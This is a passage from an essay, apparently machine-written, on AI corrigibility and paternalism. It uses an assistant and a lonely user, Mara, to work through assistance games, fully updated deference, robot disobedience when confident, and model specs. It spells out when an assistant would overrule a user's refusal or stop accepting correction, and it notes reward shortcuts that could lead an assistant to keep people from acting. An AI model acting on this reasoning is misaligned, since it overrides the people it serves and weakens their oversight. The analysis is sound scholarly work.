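Asking, if she never errs: 0.6 × 10 = 6

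Asking, if she errs with probability e: 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Asking is worse than acting at once if e is more than 0.4. More generally, if the assistant thinks that the visit would be good for Mara with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and asking is worth 10p − 10e. Asking is therefore better only when e is less than 1 − p, which means that Mara is wrong less often than the assistant expects to be. In the table, she is wrong 10% of the time.

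| Assistant's confidence that the visit would be good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking Mara | Asking is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 40% of the time |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

Mara is equally reliable in every row, but the assistant has less and less reason to ask her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a robot is certain what a person wants, it has a reason to overrule her if she ever errs. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler does not.

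The calculation treats all mistakes as equally likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, more realistically, that people err mainly when little is at stake. Under that assumption, a system has more reason to ask people about serious matters, though people do sometimes make serious mistakes about their own lives.

Designers could make the system permanently doubtful so that it always had a reason to ask, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful to the person. This loss grew when the robot had more options. An assistant that was unsure of everything about Mara would not know what to suggest to her.

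Questions also take up people's time. Spielberg and Azaria (2021), in *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, point out that if a robot asked permission every 30 seconds while cooking dinner, its owner might as well cook. They propose that a system should score each action from 0 to 1 for potential harm and ask only about those above a threshold. Designers could ask people which actions they would want the system to check with them, then set the threshold so that, say, 95% of those actions fall above it.

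The score can be crude. If the system asks before adding detergent to the laundry because detergent in a salad would be dangerous, the unnecessary question does little harm. Spielberg and Azaria admit that some harmful actions look harmless, such as putting a baby on the balcony in freezing weather. Many psychologically harmful actions look harmless too. Telling Mara that she seems lonely could hurt her, even though it involves no dangerous object or alarming verb.

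### Deference that fades

The assistant in the table has a reason to consult Mara only while she knows something it does not. *Fully updated deference* objects to relying on uncertainty for this reason. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains that the objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and targets the approach of Russell's centre at Berkeley.

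If people's behaviour is evidence of what a machine should aim for, the machine can learn that goal by observing them. Once it has learned all it can, their corrections give it no new information, and it has no further reason to accept them. A machine that expects to reach this point may have less reason to accept correction even now, because it can expect to serve its goal better later.

Designers could not avoid this by giving the machine uncertainty that no observation could remove. Mara's objections would not reduce that uncertainty either, so the machine would have no reason to defer to them. It would act on the average of the possibilities, as if that average were its fixed goal. The machine has a reason to defer to Mara only if her behaviour is informative, but then it can learn from her behaviour until that reason is gone.

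*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar pattern in a simpler model. A person gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken, and the robot infers from them what she wants. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model of her is correct, the best policy based on these inferences does at least as well, on average, as always obeying, and that it can do better only by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed an order only when it was the best one available.

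It is not always bad for a system to conclude that it knows better. Milli and colleagues think that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. Defenders of assistance games respond similarly to Yudkowsky's objection, arguing that a machine that has correctly learned what people want will resist only mistaken corrections. They say the objection therefore matters only if the machine could be wrong about what people want, and that designers should try to prevent this by making sure the possibilities it considers from the start include the true one.

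The reply is sound, but it gives up much of what made uncertainty attractive. People want to be able to correct a machine mainly in case its designers left the truth out of the possibilities it considers. If the machine defers reliably only when the truth is included, its deference is a poor safeguard against that mistake. Defenders can still argue that a machine will seldom learn everything about anyone, so some useful doubt should remain for a long time. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) recommends that an assistant stay uncertain about a person's condition as well as her preferences, and that it preserve her means of correcting or stopping it. This seems sensible for needs, because Mara's condition may change even if her preferences do not.

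### When the model of the person is wrong

Milli and colleagues also tested robots whose models of what the person cared about either left things out or included irrelevant extras. Leaving things out was more dangerous. A robot with that kind of model obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot whose model included extras obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but still did better than the purely obedient one.

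Suppose the assistant's model of Mara includes sleep, company and entertainment but not her book. Whenever she turns down an invitation to write, it has to conclude that she dislikes company or has made a mistake. After a year of such evenings, it might be almost certain that she neglects herself. More observation would only make it more confident, because it has no way to represent the real explanation.

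*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in a system's starting assumptions or reward model can leave it with no incentive to listen to people.

Milli and colleagues suggest one way to detect missing features. For an initial period, the robot obeys every order and records how often its model would have led it to do the same. If the orders often make no sense under the model, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations with an initial period of ten orders, this improved the results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were. In Mara's case, her repeated refusals would count as a sign that the assistant had misunderstood her. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

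A person may be unable to correct a robot even when its model includes the right possibility. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, the first shape requires a block at the side, while the second allows a block at the side or on top. The person wants the first shape, so she puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that she is acting as she would alone. In that case, she was certain to make this move if she wanted the first shape, and had an even chance of making it if she wanted the second. If the robot's initial probability for the first shape was b, it is now

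b / (b + ½ × (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b was 0.3, the new probability is about 0.46, so the robot still gives the second shape the higher probability and completes it. The person had no better move. Whenever the robot starts by giving the wrong shape a probability above two-thirds, nothing she can do at this point will stop it from building that shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve the problem by having the robot treat her move as a message. Someone who wants the second shape and understands how the robot reasons has a reason to put the block on top, so a block at the side indicates the first shape. A robot that expects people to signal this way can work out the goal at once. They prove that the method works for problems in which people can tell the robot their goal in a single step.

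The distinction also matters when people say what they want. If Mara says "please stop mentioning my sister", a system that treats this as just another piece of behaviour might take it as further evidence that she is isolated. The system should give her request far more weight if it recognises that she is trying to tell it something.

Spizzirri raises a problem that none of these methods can solve. In an assistance game, the machine is uncertain which reward function a person has but assumes that there is one. If some of Mara's values are too hard to compare, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, she has no true reward function, but the system may still become confident in one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a safe system must also allow for incomplete preferences, where a person neither prefers one of two options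 nor is indifferent between them. Such a system would sometimes have to conclude that the choice was open and leave it to Mara.

### Assistance games on a larger scale

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

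With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. Laidlaw and colleagues had more success by separating prediction from action. Their neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated person, it built about 26% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 245 to 179.

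Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. If someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often worked out what was wrong and removed the others.

These results show that assistance games can work with a huge number of possible goals, and that an uncertain assistant can learn a lot from a small correction. But the researchers gave each participant a plan to follow, so each had a definite goal and knew what it was. Mara has no such plan for her year. The experiment tests whether a system can find out someone's goal, but not what it should do if it thinks that goal is the wrong one.

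Laidlaw and colleagues also mention a risk in one shortcut they tried, rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. This could give it a reason to keep the person from building so that it could do the work itself. A companion app rewarded only for the company it provided would have a similar reason to discourage its users from seeing friends.

They suggest that developers could train chat assistants in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed it. Because the judgment would be based on the real task, the assistant would gain little by merely seeming helpful and would have a reason to ask questions when the task was unclear. The method suits programming, where hidden tests can show whether the code works. To train an assistant for people like Mara, someone would have to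 write down what each simulated user needed, and the assistant would learn that writer's view of loneliness.

### Whether a refusal is evidence or a limit

Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that a visit from her sister would be good for Mara, and thinks that she is wrong about such things 10% of the time. It asks her, and she says no. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the visit would be good for her is now

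0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.095 / 0.14 ≈ 0.68

Her refusal has lowered the estimate considerably, but inviting her sister still has an expected value of about 0.68 × 10 − 0.32 × 10 = 3.6. If the refusal is only evidence, and the assistant aims only at her good, it should invite the sister anyway. This would be paternalism, overriding a person's choice for her own good, and most people would say the assistant has no right to do it.

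A designer could add a penalty to the calculation because people dislike being overruled, but whatever its size, the assistant will still override Mara once it thinks enough is at stake. With a penalty of 10 points, the visit would no longer be worthwhile. But if the visit mattered ten times as much, its expected value would be about 36, and the same penalty would not prevent it.

If Mara's refusal is a limit, by contrast, the assistant may not invite her sister no matter how confident it is, because the decision is hers whether or not she is a good judge. The assistant can still ask for her reasons, tell her what it has noticed, or raise the subject again a month later unless she has asked it to stop. The limit applies only to what the assistant does to her life without her consent, so it does not oblige the assistant to do everything she asks.

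Any such limit needs exceptions, since the car should not have to obey the toddler who refuses to go to preschool. But if the assistant took Mara's disagreement with it as proof of poor judgement, none of her refusals would count. Designers therefore have to base the test of competence on something else, such as her age or a serious illness that affects her thinking.

Someone who thinks preferences are only evidence of welfare can accept all of this, and Hausman's caution about coercion suggests that he would. But the protection comes from a separate principle about what others may do to a person, and a system designed only to promote her welfare would lack that principle.

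The constitutive reading does not rule out paternalism either. On Wiggins's view, Mara may need company even while she refuses it, so others still have a reason to provide it. A system that aimed to satisfy her informed preferences could also override what she says now because it thinks she would answer differently if she were better informed. Only the simplest preference theory rules out such an argument.

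### Letting people in need help decide

Political philosophers have long worried that policies based on needs are paternalistic. To treat people consistently, an outside body has to decide what each of them needs, and it may get this wrong or abuse its power. Griffin gives the example of scholars who would rather have a library than exercise equipment. Critics also fear that people who receive help will stop trying to meet their own needs. Adam Smith thought nothing corrupted the mind so much as dependency, and that commerce between equals protected people from it.

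According to *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, needs theorists reply that the critics wrongly assume people in need will have no say. Braybrooke, like Doyal and Gough, holds that the procedures for settling questions of need should include people in need, who can help decide what they need and how best to meet those needs.

The difference between needs and satisfiers suggests how this might work for Mara. Large studies can show that isolation is usually harmful, but Mara knows much more about which people she finds good company and whether a weekly dinner would be enough. An assistant could tell her about this research and leave the rest to her.

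However, the reply answers the charge of paternalism only if people in need do more than supply information. If they only help others reach the right answer, a system that could predict what they would say could leave them out. Braybrooke, and Doyal and Gough, are also mainly concerned with public policy. A panel that included lonely people might decide that assistants should encourage lonely users to phone a friend. That would be fairer than letting engineers set the policy, but Mara could still object that nobody had asked *her*.

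### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that tell their models to treat a user's words partly as evidence of what the user means. In Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to look for the need behind a request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warns against deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The instruction could mean that, but hardly any user would intend it.

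Under the Model Spec, users' wishes are binding once they are clear and no higher rule applies. The October 2025 version distinguishes rules that users cannot change from defaults that they can override without showing that the change is good for them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists respect for users' freedom among the Model Spec's purposes, and explains why models should follow instructions instead of pursuing what they judge to be beneficial. When OpenAI announced a revision in February 2025, it said that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions". This wording implies that the decision belongs to users even though they can decide badly.

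OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that a further update on 18 August clarified the principles for relational interactions with teenagers and how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Special rules for teenagers are based on age, whether or not a user agrees with the model. Pointing out a false premise respects the user's right to decide. If Ron asks for the useless medicine, an assistant can tell him that it will not cure his pneumonia and let him choose.

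Anthropic's constitution weighs wellbeing alongside autonomy, and it leaves more to the model's judgement about the user's good because it treats reliance as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Suppose Mara says she is happy to rely on Claude for company. Her autonomy is a reason to accept this. But under the test for reliance, her statement is only evidence of what she would think on reflection, and a confident model might conclude that she would think differently.

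She is protected in this case because Claude is supposed to do so little about it. It is only meant to keep supporting her while showing that it cares about her other sources of support. If it has misjudged her, she hears a remark she did not need, and she can still spend her evenings as she likes.
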